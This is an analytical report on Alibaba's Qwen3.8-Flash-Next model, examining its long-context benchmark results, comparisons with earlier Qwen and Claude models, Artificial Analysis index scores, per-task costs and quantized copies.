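AA-LCR, a test from Artificial Analysis, requires the model to combine information from several real documents, not just retrieve it. The test has 100 questions, with document sets that average about 100,000 tokens each. Of these questions, 63 are about company reports, and the rest are about material such as legal texts, academic papers and government consultations.

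Artificial Analysis gives a sample question about a set of quarterly reports. The model has to identify which company's operating income fell by 13.5% from the previous quarter, and in which quarter, then find that company's adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit, for the same quarter. The answer is Equinix, with $901 million.

The prompt contains all the documents, followed by the question. Another model then judges whether the answer agrees with the official one. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that individual human testers typically answered 40% to 60% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, though each question was solved by at least one tester.

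Flash-Next scored 80% on AA-LCR v1.1, compared with 77% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. The test has 100 questions, so the standard error is about 4 points for each score and about 5.8 for the difference, which is too small to show which model is better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has the top score, 88.7%, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*.

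Older results are not a suitable basis for comparison. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 corrected the official answers to 16 questions, added an instruction about the grading and changed the judge to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's o3 led with 69% in August 2025, but that was on the earlier version.

The questions are also public, so they may be in training data. Mercor, a company that produces data and evaluations for AI developers, has added 89 questions of its own. The best score is 82.8% on Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR)* leaderboard, which covers the public questions, and 74.4% on *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended*, which covers all 189. If one model holds both records, it answered only about 65% of the new questions correctly. The new questions may be harder, and training on the public ones could also contribute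 to the gap, but neither explanation is specific to Flash-Next.

The AA-LCR result is still useful because an outside evaluator tested the model after post-training, on a task close to real office work. It shows that Flash-Next can connect facts from different documents even though each QSA layer attends to only about 2% of a 100,000-token input at a time. But these inputs are well within the native window, so the result does not show how the model performs on longer ones.

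### Speed at 1 million tokens

In Qwen's measurements at 1 million tokens, QSA was 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill, when the model processes the input, and 4.9 times as fast in decode, when it writes its output. Its advantage began at about 64K tokens, so users will notice little difference on short inputs.

The speedup from having a layer attend to 2,048 tokens instead of 1 million is smaller than the nearly 500-fold reduction in tokens, because the indexer still has to score all 250,000 blocks for each new token. Averaging in blocks of four cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter, but the total still grows with the square of the input length.

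Both figures are for the attention module alone, and only 12 of the 48 layers contain one. The Gated DeltaNet layers, the experts and the rest of the model take as long as before. If attention accounts for a share $f$ of the prefill time, the whole model becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/7.6}.$$

The overall speedup would be 1.8x if full attention took half the time and 3.3x if it took 80%. Qwen has not published the actual share.

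NVIDIA also cites an Alibaba measurement of complete models, in which Flash-Next processed input 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3.7-Plus at 1 million tokens. This figure is closer to what a customer would experience, but QSA is only one reason for it, since Qwen3.7-Plus also uses almost three times as many parameters per token. The measurement assumed that 90% of the input was already in the cache, which is realistic for an agent that resends its history at every step but not for someone who submits a new set of documents.

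### Long agent runs and Flash's default window

Flash-Next's scores on DeepSWE, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual come from runs with a 256K window, the range in which its retrieval works well. They don't indicate how it would perform in runs that reach 500,000 tokens.

Longer runs are likely to contain situations that resemble MRCR. A coding agent may open the same file before and after several edits, or run the same tests ten times with slightly different results. If it confuses an old version with the current one, it may try to fix a bug that no longer exists. The MRCR scores could overstate this danger, since an agent usually needs the latest version, which is probably easier to pick out than the sixth of eight versions. Searching for a function with a distinctive name is more like RULER and should remain fairly reliable.

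Both tests also specify exactly what the model has to find. In an agent run, the model has to identify which earlier details matter. For example, an agent filling in a travel claim may have read the limit on daily allowances 200,000 tokens earlier, and the form may not mention it. A high retrieval score does not show that the model would look for such a detail without being told to.

Flash-Next fills its context window quickly because it keeps its reasoning from all earlier steps by default. Qwen recommends this setting for agents because it makes decisions more consistent and avoids repeated reasoning. Users can instead keep only the reasoning since the latest user message. Qwen also advises allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final response. Together, these allowances exceed the native window even without counting the prompt.

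Flash accepts about 1 million tokens by default, but it may not use inputs of that length well. Hsieh and colleagues distinguish a model's claimed length from its effective length, the longest input it still handles satisfactorily. All 17 models they tested in 2024 had claimed lengths of at least 32K tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at 32K. Flash-Next's effective length is at least 512K tokens for finding distinctive facts and about 256K for telling similar passages apart.

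Alibaba has not published either test for Flash. The service may handle long inputs better than the early version of Flash-Next that Qwen tested, for example because of further training. Until someone measures this, it is safer to assume that Flash has the same weakness. Users can partly work around it by having the agent reopen each file before editing it, which puts the current version near the end of the context.

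## Comparison with earlier Qwen models

Flash-Next scores higher than Qwen3.7-Plus on all 13 of Alibaba's coding and agentic tests, although it uses about a third as many parameters per token. The gains could come from the new architecture, other changes in pretraining, or post-training. The Qwen Team also published scores for the base models, which help separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

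### The base models

The table gives the results in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, in per cent:

| Test | What it covers | Flash-Next base | Qwen3.8-27B base | Qwen3.7-Plus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 90.36 | 87.51 | 90.43 |
| MMLU-Redux | MMLU questions with errors corrected | 90.68 | 87.26 | 91.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 73.23 | 68.60 | 70.90 |
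| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions in many fields | 51.36 | 44.86 | 48.42 |
| BBH | reasoning puzzles | 90.87 | 89.56 | 89.41 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 51.42 | 45.01 | 51.52 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 93.29 | 93.18 | 92.95 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 72.78 | 60.54 | 74.38 |
| EvalPlus | short Python functions | 78.76 | 76.05 | 78.06 |
| MultiPL-E | short programs in eight languages | 79.09 | 74.50 | 81.68 |
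| SWEBench-Pretrain | similarity to real code fixes | 50.99 | 41.66 | 49.24 |
| MGSM | school mathematics in several languages | 89.33 | 86.37 | 85.42 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | 84.86 | 79.74 | 84.53 |
| INCLUDE | regional knowledge in many languages | 78.40 | 74.37 | 78.90 |

Flash-Next's base model leads the Qwen3.7-Plus base on eight of 14 tests and trails it by at most 2.6 points on the other six. Its average lead is 0.6 points. It beats the Qwen3.8-27B base on every test, by 4.7 points on average.

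On the three coding tests, Flash-Next is slightly ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus on EvalPlus and SWEBench-Pretrain and 2.6 points behind on MultiPL-E. These gaps are too small to mean much. In a separate comparison of sparse and full attention in the same report, Flash-Next's base model scores 72.3 on EvalPlus, 6.5 points below its score in the table. Qwen does not explain the difference, which could come from a different training checkpoint or different prompts. The safest reading is that the base models of Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus are equally good at coding.

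### What SWEBench-Pretrain measures

A base model cannot reliably work as an agent, so Qwen designed a simpler test that uses the same kind of problem as SWE-bench. The prompt contains a description of the problem and the relevant code files, and the model writes a patch. Qwen scores the patch by its textual similarity to the developers' own fix, without running the code.

Flash-Next's 50.99 measures how similar its patches are to the real fixes, not the share of bugs it fixed. Suppose a program checks `count > limit` where it should check `count >= limit`. A patch that uses `count == limit` would score highly because it is almost identical to the real fix, although it is wrong. A patch that uses `not count < limit` would work but look less similar. The model also doesn't have to find the relevant files or respond to failed tests, as an agent would.

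### A ninth of the training compute

Qwen puts the training compute of Flash-Next's base model at roughly a ninth of that of Qwen3.7-Plus. The figure follows from a standard approximation. For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to learn from it. With $N$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the total is

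$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Flash-Next has 6 billion active parameters to Qwen3.7-Plus's 17 billion, and it trained on about a third as many tokens:

$$\frac{C_{\text{Flash-Next}}}{C_{\text{3.7-Plus}}} \approx \frac{6}{17} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.118,$$

or about 1/8.5. The report does not give the token counts themselves. If they were 10 trillion and 30 trillion, for example, training would have taken about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations for Flash-Next and $3.1 \times 10^{24}$ for Qwen3.7-Plus.

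The saving in money may be smaller, because the chips still have to hold all 125 billion parameters of the main model during training. The comparison is also between base models, so it almost certainly excludes post-training, which can be expensive for agents because they must be trained on long tasks.

Qwen's experiments with smaller models suggest where some of the saving came from. The new gated residual carries information between layers in four parallel streams instead of one. It added 2.1 points on EvalPlus and almost 5 on MultiPL-E. The n-gram embeddings added 1.0 point on EvalPlus and 0.1 on MultiPL-E, but 4.8 on MATH. Larger training batches and a higher learning rate raised the average on seven non-coding tests from 56.4 to 60.6. These gains come from different models, so they can't be added together.

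Qwen also compared the new architecture with that of Qwen3.5 during the first 276 billion tokens of Flash-Next's training, using the same data and optimizer. The new architecture lowered the loss by 0.058. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Since $e^{0.058} \approx 1.06$, the geometric mean of $p$ was about 6% higher. This is good evidence that the architecture made pretraining more efficient. Changes in the training data may have contributed too, but Qwen did not test their effect separately.

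### From base model to finished model

The base models of Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus score about the same, so base scores do little to explain Flash-Next's large lead in agentic work. This is even clearer with Qwen3.8-27B, whose base model is weaker than that of Qwen3.7-Plus on 11 of the 14 base-model tests. The finished Qwen3.8-27B still beats Qwen3.7-Plus on 11 of the 13 coding and agentic tests, including DeepSWE (42.2 to 16.5) and JobBench (33.4 to 27.6). The exceptions are SWE-bench Multilingual and ClawEval-MM.

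Qwen3.7-Plus still beats Qwen3.8-27B on tests that depend more on knowledge or perception. In Unsloth's copy of the model card, it leads by 1.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; by 3.9 on HLE, a broad expert exam; and by 3.8 on LVBench, a test of understanding long videos. Alibaba's changes to Qwen3.8-27B mainly improved its performance on agentic tasks.

Three visual tests show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Alibaba ran them with and without "CI", which probably stands for code interpreter, a tool that lets the model run programs while it works on a question. The BabyVision scores come from Qwen's card for the 27B model. Each cell gives the score without the tool, then with it:

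| Test | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 90.6 → 95.7 | 90.0 → 94.6 | 90.3 → 88.7 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 84.6 → 90.6 | 83.7 → 90.2 | 85.8 → 85.9 |
| BabyVision (visual reasoning) | – | 65.7 → 85.6 | 64.7 → 70.4 |

Without the tool, the models score within about 2 points of each other on every test. With it, the two August models improve by 5 to 20 points, while Qwen3.7-Plus gains 6 points on BabyVision and none on the other two tests. The August models seem to have learned to use the tool much better, which is a typical aim of post-training.

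The card for Qwen3.8-27B also includes its predecessor from April, Qwen3.6-27B. Both are dense models with 27 billion parameters, and Qwen describes the Qwen3.8 series as built on the architectural foundation of Qwen3.5. Neither size nor a new architecture is therefore likely to explain the difference between them. The next table adds Flash-Next, but only on tests where Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-27B have identical scores in both August cards, which suggests that Alibaba used the same version and settings:

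| Test | Qwen3.6-27B (April) | Qwen3.8-27B (August) | Flash-Next (August) | Share of the total gain already in Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 36.2 | 42.3 | 48.1 | 51% |
| CoWorkBench | 61.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 | 75% |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass@1 | 10.6 | 20.4 | 24.3 | 72% |
| ClawEval-MM, pass@3 | 42.6 | 57.4 | 64.4 | 68% |
| RecreationBench | 29.8 | 47.1 | 49.9 | 86% |
| AndroidWorld | 70.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 82% |
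| Vision2Web | 45.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 94% |

On six of the seven tests, Qwen3.8-27B had already made more than half of the total gain without the new architecture. On JobBench, it had made 11.6 of the 33.9 points. The table omits DeepSWE because Alibaba used different harnesses in the two model cards. Qwen3.6-27B scored only 13.3 on that test, close to Qwen3.7-Plus's score. On GPQA Diamond, the 27B model improved by only 1.4 points between April and August.

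Given these results, post-training is the most likely source of much of the improvement in agentic work. The results don't prove this, because pretraining may have changed in ways that the 14 base tests don't detect. For example, developers can add records of agents at work to the later stages of pretraining. A base model trained on these records might do no better on exam questions but be much easier to turn into a good agent.

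Base scores can also miss differences that appear only after post-training. Qwen tried a lighter version of the gated residual in which each layer read only two of the four streams. The base model's scores barely changed, but quality fell clearly after post-training, so Qwen dropped it. A cleaner experiment would be to give the old Qwen3.7-Plus base the same post-training as the August models. If it then scored about as well as Flash-Next on DeepSWE, post-training would explain nearly all of the 42-point gap. Alibaba does not appear to have published such a test.

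### Flash-Next's lead over Qwen3.8-27B

The two August models came out twelve days apart, so their post-training was probably similar. Flash-Next's stronger base model is a plausible reason for its lead, but it doesn't explain why the lead is 16.5 points on DeepSWE and only 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Both tests used a 256K context window, so better handling of long inputs should have helped on both.

The harness may partly explain why Flash-Next's lead varies between tests. Flash-Next leads by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, 1.1 on Vision2Web and 5.8 on NL2Repo-Bench, all of which Alibaba ran in Claude Code. It leads by 7.2 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which used mini-SWE-agent, and its DeepSWE score also comes from mini-SWE-agent. However, Qwen3.8-27B's 42.2 on DeepSWE is also its score in Claude Code, according to its model card. Flash-Next's lead within Claude Code can therefore be at most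 16.5 points and may be much smaller. Five tests that also differ in content are too few to confirm this explanation. Running both models on DeepSWE in each harness would show whether it is right.

Flash-Next has a clearer advantage in efficiency. From the published configuration files, the same user calculated how much data each model must read from memory to generate one token when the 256K window is full. At 16 bits per number, the result was 66.4 GiB for Qwen3.8-27B and 11.5 GiB for Flash-Next. Most of the difference comes from Flash-Next's smaller number of active parameters, and the rest from Qwen Sparse Attention. Flash-Next could therefore finish long tasks sooner even where the two models score the same, if the hardware has enough memory for its much larger total size.

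### Qwen3.8-Max and the older Flash models

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model of the same generation, on 3 August. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026) gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen's release list dates the open-weight Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B to 12 August. The name indicates 95 billion active parameters, about 16 times as many as Flash-Next.

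Alibaba left Qwen3.8-Max out of the tables for both Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-27B, so readers cannot tell from them how much performance they would give up by choosing either smaller model. Comparing scores from separate tables is unreliable, since Qwen3.7-Plus has different scores in the two August cards.

Alibaba's choice of comparison models gives a rough idea of the gap between Qwen3.8-Max and Flash-Next. According to ChinaTechNews, the company compared Qwen3.8-Max with Claude Fable 5, which the article calls the current frontier, and described the scores as comparable and occasionally better. It compared Flash-Next with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

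The two August tables also omit the earlier Flash models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Qwen3.6-Flash. The first Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models came out in February and April, before DeepSWE, OSWorld 2.0 and Toolathlon Verified were released. Launch scores for the older Flash models therefore cannot cover these tests, and a fair comparison would require new runs. Until someone publishes them, the results for Qwen3.6-27B are a better guide to Alibaba's progress since the spring, although it is a dense model and not a direct predecessor of Flash.

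### The first Qwen4 models

Alibaba has since released two models of the generation that Flash-Next previewed, starting with Qwen4-Max in mid-November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens. According to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), it scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Qwen4-Max is far larger than Flash-Next, so its results are weak evidence of how models of Flash-Next's size perform.

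Qwen4-35B-A3B is a much closer comparison. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) dates the release of its weights to 4 December and describes it as a model for local use and coding. Going by its name, it has 3 billion active parameters, half as many as Flash-Next. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists 57 billion parameters in total. The 22 billion not counted in its name are probably mostly n-gram embeddings, which Qwen also left out of Flash-Next's headline figure.

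merve and Yakefu (2026), in *Welcome Qwen 4*, the launch post on Hugging Face, call the new model comparable to Flash-Next and better on some tasks. The Japanese news site らぼまる quotes the sentence in *Qwen4-35B-A3B、Hugging Faceに公開 マルチモーダルMoE* (2026) and cautions that it is only the developer's own assessment. If it holds for coding and agentic work, Alibaba halved the number of active parameters in a little over three months without losing performance. The quoted sentence does not name the tasks, however. To confirm the claim, someone would have to run both models on tests such as DeepSWE and JobBench under the same conditions.

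## Measurements by outside evaluators

The most detailed outside results for Flash-Next appear to come from Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, Flash-Next scored 40 on the company's Intelligence Index, eight points more than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort. Flash-Next cost about a fifth as much per task as Sonnet 5 but took more than three times as long.

### How the index works

Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, with the same prompts and tools. Two of its office tests use Stirrup, a harness the company developed and published. The company sets the temperature to 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value, so Flash-Next probably ran at Qwen's recommended 1.0. If a request to a model's server fails, its software retries the request up to 30 times so that brief outages don't count as wrong answers.

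The index is a weighted average of the test scores. GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase produce Elo ratings instead of percentages, so Artificial Analysis first converts each rating $R$ to a score between 0 and 100:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{R - 500}{2000}.$$

Flash-Next's rating of 1647 on GDPval-AA, for example, becomes a score of 57. The last column below applies the weights to the difference between the two models:

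| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | Contribution to Flash-Next's lead, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 1587 | 1178 | +3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 25% | 5% | +2.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | 1647 | 1308 | +1.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 56% | 32% | +1.2 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 16% | 9% | +0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 38% | 36% | +0.2 |
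| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | 80% | 77% | +0.2 |
| SciCode | 10% | 51% | 54% | −0.3 |
| CritPt | 10% | 11% | 15% | −0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | −10 | −4 | not calculable from these scores |
| **Intelligence Index** | | **40** | **32** | **+8** |

The first four tests, which are agentic, make up 40% of the index but account for practically all of Flash-Next's lead. On the others, the models are close or Sonnet 5 is ahead. In SciCode, the model gets a scientific problem, background notes and the code for the earlier steps, and has to write the Python function for the next step. CritPt contains physics research problems. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Both models have negative scores on it because they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

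Sonnet 5 might do better at a different setting, since some Claude models have a "max" effort level above "high". It is not completely certain which of Alibaba's models Artificial Analysis tested. The listed prices, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens, match Alibaba Cloud's Singapore prices for Flash at an exchange rate of 7.29 yuan to the dollar, but the listed name, open licence and 256K window are those of Flash-Next. Artificial Analysis most likely tested Flash-Next through Alibaba's own service.

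### The four agentic tests

GDPval-AA uses 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval dataset, which covers 44 occupations. The agent receives a request, often with reference files, and must produce finished documents, spreadsheets or presentations. It can search the web, run code and view images, and has up to 250 turns. When its history fills 70% of the context window, about 183,000 tokens for Flash-Next, the harness has the agent write a summary and clears the earlier turns. The test therefore depends less on retrieval from very long inputs than it would without the summaries.

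AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as Slack exports, interview transcripts and board papers. The agent works without internet access and has to find the relevant files itself. Each task is a separate run, and later tasks may come with a standard version of the earlier work, so that an early mistake doesn't affect the rest of the project. The rating combines a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria with comparisons of analytical quality and presentation.

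AutomationBench-AA is the most tightly controlled of the four. Its 657 tasks come from a private part of a benchmark by Zapier, which makes software for connecting business applications. The agent works in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Salesforce and Zendesk, and has to find and call the right APIs within 50 turns. A script then checks whether the agent achieved its objectives and whether it violated any guardrails.

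Suppose a task is to update ten customer records and leave all others alone. An agent that updates eight would score 80%, while one that updates all ten and also changes an eleventh would score zero. Flash-Next's 56% is therefore an average score that includes partial credit. Its 24-point lead over Sonnet 5 is about nine times the standard error of the difference, which is at most 2.7 points. Because the tasks are private and no AI judge scores them, this result is the strongest evidence that Flash-Next is better than Sonnet 5 at operating business software under these conditions.

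Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. The agent works in a command line through mini-SWE-agent, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and averages the results. Flash-Next's score of 25% corresponds to about 50 successful runs out of 198, and Sonnet 5's score of 5% corresponds to about ten.

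The standard error of the difference is at most 6 points, so Flash-Next's 20-point lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The harness may still have helped Flash-Next, which achieved its published DeepSWE score in the same one, and Sonnet 5 might do better in Anthropic's Claude Code. But the harness never shortens the agent's history, which could hurt Flash-Next on very long runs because its context window is a quarter the size of Sonnet 5's.

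Flash-Next still failed three quarters of its Terminal-Bench runs. Someone who gave it similar work would need a reliable way to check the results.

### What an Elo difference means

On GDPval-AA, an AI judge sees two models' work on the same task, without their names, and decides which is better. A statistical model then finds the ratings that best fit all these decisions. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of comparisons that model A wins against model B, with a tie counted as half a win, is

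$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

Flash-Next's lead of 339 points over Sonnet 5 gives an expected win rate of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.85})$, or about 88%. The formula depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so Flash-Next's rating of 1647 doesn't measure how many tasks it completed correctly. Both models could have made serious mistakes on a task that one of them won.

Version 2 of the test sets the rating of human experts' work at 1000. Flash-Next is rated 647 points higher, so the formula predicts that the judges would prefer its work about 98% of the time. This is weak evidence that Flash-Next works better than professionals, because AI judges may reward thoroughness and neat formatting and miss errors that an expert would notice. Also, after an initial phase, Artificial Analysis mainly compares models with similar ratings, so the estimate of this very wide gap depends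 largely on a chain of comparisons with models in between.

These problems affect the comparison with Sonnet 5 less, since both sets of files came from AI models in the same harness. Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three, which currently includes a Claude model but no Qwen model. If the judges favoured models from their own families, that would help Sonnet 5.

Artificial Analysis calculates the AA-Briefcase rating from direct comparisons and from artificial matches based on the checklist results. The 409-point lead would mean a win rate of about 91% if the rating came only from direct comparisons. Because the rating also includes the artificial matches, the 91% does not predict how often a reader would prefer Flash-Next's report.

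Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest model of the same generation, has a GDPval-AA rating of 1739, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. That is 92 points above Flash-Next and implies that the judges would prefer the larger model's work 63% of the time. Artificial Analysis may have changed judges between the two measurements, so the exact figure is uncertain.

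### Scores from different index versions

In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort. Willison (2026) called the Qwen model "a truly astonishing model" for its size. Flash-Next's score of 40 looks like a large step backwards by comparison.

However, the two figures come from different versions of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420* uses version 4.1.1, on which the 27B model scores 52. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* uses version 4.3, on which the same model scores 34. On version 4.3, Flash-Next leads Qwen3.8-27B by 6 points.

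The scores fell because Artificial Analysis made the index harder. In September, it removed GPQA Diamond, on which Flash-Next scores 91.7% in Alibaba's measurements. It added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0. In GDP.pdf, models answer questions about long professional documents, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, about 13 on average. Replacing a test on which a model scores 90% with one on which it scores 16% lowers its index score by 7.4 points if both tests have a weight of 10%.

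Flash-Next probably scored 55.8 on the older version, 4.1.1. The figure comes from LLMBase, a site that offers access to models and republishes figures from Artificial Analysis. LLMBase does not name the version, but 4.1.1 was in use when Flash-Next came out. If the figure is from that version, Flash-Next led Qwen3.8-27B by about 4 points and nearly matched the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, which The Decoder puts at 56.

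The current version of the Artificial Analysis index is 5.0.1, and Flash-Next may not have a score on it yet. Raschka (2026), who includes the index in a gallery of model architectures, found on 2 November that 87 of the gallery's models had Artificial Analysis pages, but only 15 of those had a version 5.0 total.

Flash-Next's September results are not enough to estimate a score. Four tests from version 4.3 remain, with a combined weight of 35%, and Flash-Next would earn about 14 of those 35 points if its results stayed the same. The other 65% comes from new or revised tests. One of them, FrontierCode 2.0, would be especially informative about coding because it grades whether a change is good enough for a project's maintainers to accept.

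Comparing scores from different versions can reverse the order of two models. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives a September release of Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model a score of 34, below Flash-Next's 40. But the page also recommends Qwen4-Max as a replacement, so the 34 must date from mid-November or later and almost certainly comes from version 5.0 or 5.0.1.

### Lower reasoning effort

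Artificial Analysis has tested Qwen3.8-27B at several levels of reasoning effort. The results are the closest available guide to what Flash-Next might lose at its lower settings, for which there seem to be no published index scores:

| Qwen3.8-27B's setting | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Share of the xhigh score kept on version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | 52 | 34 | 100% |
| medium | 44 | 28 | 82% |
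| low | 43 | 26 | 76% |
| reasoning off | 35 | 22 | 65% |

The drop from xhigh to medium is much larger than the drop from medium to low on both versions. If Flash-Next kept the same shares, it would score about 33 at medium, 31 at low and 26 with reasoning off. These estimates are rough because the two models have different architectures and may have learned to use the settings differently. The index covers ten tests and several thousand questions, so the decline in the 27B model is unlikely to be due to chance results on a few tasks.

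Lower effort may also save less money than expected. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis names xhigh as the cheapest setting of Qwen3.8-27B, at $0.82 per task. That would fit Qwen's warning that an agent that reasons less can fail and retry more often. But Artificial Analysis may have had cost data only for xhigh, and on version 4.1.1 the cheapest setting was low, at $0.26. Users who want to save money would therefore need to measure the cost of completed tasks at each setting.

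### Tokens, cost and time

Flash-Next's price per output token is about 21 times lower than Sonnet 5's, but its cost per task is only about 5 times lower:

| Per task, weighted as in the index | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 108,000 | 44,000 |
| of which reasoning | 72,000 | 28,000 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.47 | $10.00 |
| Cost of output | $0.05 | $0.44 |
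| All other costs | $0.32 | $1.35 |
| Total cost | $0.37 | $1.79 |
| Time to write the output | 1,455 seconds | 434 seconds |

Flash-Next writes about 2.5 times as many tokens as Sonnet 5, which offsets part of its price advantage. Its 108,000 output tokens cost about 5 cents at $0.47 per million, while Sonnet 5's output costs 44 cents, almost nine times as much.

The rest of the advantage disappears on the input side, which accounts for most of both models' costs. Because an agent resends its history at every step, the input grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step adds $k$ tokens, the model reads

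$$k\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens over $n$ steps, so a run with twice as many steps needs about four times as much input. The Decoder describes a real example from GDPval-AA. Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task where its predecessor had taken 14, and its input grew 15-fold. The formula predicts a factor of about 20 if every step adds the same amount.

Flash-Next's new and cached input tokens each cost about one-thirteenth as much as Sonnet 5's, but its other costs are only about a quarter of Sonnet 5's. If a similar share of input came from the cache, Flash-Next must have used roughly three times as many input tokens per task. Artificial Analysis does not give the number of steps, so it is unclear whether the extra input came from more steps, longer histories or both.

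Five attempts with Flash-Next cost $1.85, about as much as one with Sonnet 5. Flash-Next also cost less than half as much per task as Qwen3.8-27B at xhigh. Extra attempts are useful when results can be checked automatically, as with a program that has a good test suite, because the user can keep the attempt that passes. They are much less useful for a market report, because someone has to read each version in full.

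However, Flash-Next needed about 24 minutes to write its output for an average task, compared with about 7 for Sonnet 5. Both figures exclude the time spent reading input and running tools, so a user would wait longer. Despite Flash-Next's few active parameters, the hosted service generated only 54 tokens per second, slightly fewer than Sonnet 5's 60. Speed also depends on the hardware and how many customers share it. The delay would hardly matter for a batch of jobs run overnight, but a programmer waiting for each answer would notice it.

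### KingBench and republished scores

MindStudio's *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next Benchmarks* reports results from KingBench, a small hobbyist test with eight tasks, each worth up to 10 points. Flash-Next scored 56 out of 80, and GLM-5.3-Flash, a competing model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 63:

| Task | Flash-Next | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of three elevators | 5 | 6 |
| 3D contact lens case | 8 | 7 |
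| 3D folding table with a slider | 2 | 7 |
| Drawing of a panda eating a burger | 6 | 8 |
| Bow-and-arrow game | 8 | 8 |
| Counting problem in mathematics | 10 | 10 |
| Training a small model and building a web page for it | 10 | 10 |
| 3D wristwatch | 7 | 7 |

The folding table task accounts for five of the seven points between the models. If we treat the eight tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the total gap has a standard error of about 5.3 points, based on the differences between the models' scores on each task, so a different choice of tasks could easily have closed or reversed the gap. MindStudio does not say how many attempts each model had, or what separated a 6 from an 8.

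Both models got full marks on the only KingBench task described as agentic, so the test doesn't show which is the better agent. Flash-Next's failure on the folding table shows that it can produce badly broken 3D graphics, but one failure isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

Many other sites repeat Alibaba's numbers, which adds no independent evidence and can introduce mistakes. For example, SemiAnalysis lists 25.2 for Flash-Next on Agents' Last Exam, but Alibaba's table gives 24.3 for Flash-Next and 25.2 for DeepSeek's model, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

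SemiAnalysis's AgentX test measures how fast different chips run Flash-Next. It replays the pattern of recorded agent sessions but fills them with artificial tokens. The results can help a company choose hardware, but they don't show whether the model solves the tasks.

### Compressed copies

Many people who run Flash-Next on their own computers use a compressed, or quantized, copy. The main model and the n-gram table together have 176 billion parameters, which take up about 352 GB at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. According to MindStudio, 4-bit copies take up 94 to 111 GB, and the smallest copies about 72 GB.

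Compression rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values. With evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, for example, 8 bits allow 256 values and a rounding error of at most 0.004, while 4 bits allow only 16 values and an error of up to 0.067. To limit this error, the software usually divides the parameters into small blocks and scales each block separately, so that one very large parameter doesn't reduce the precision of all the others.

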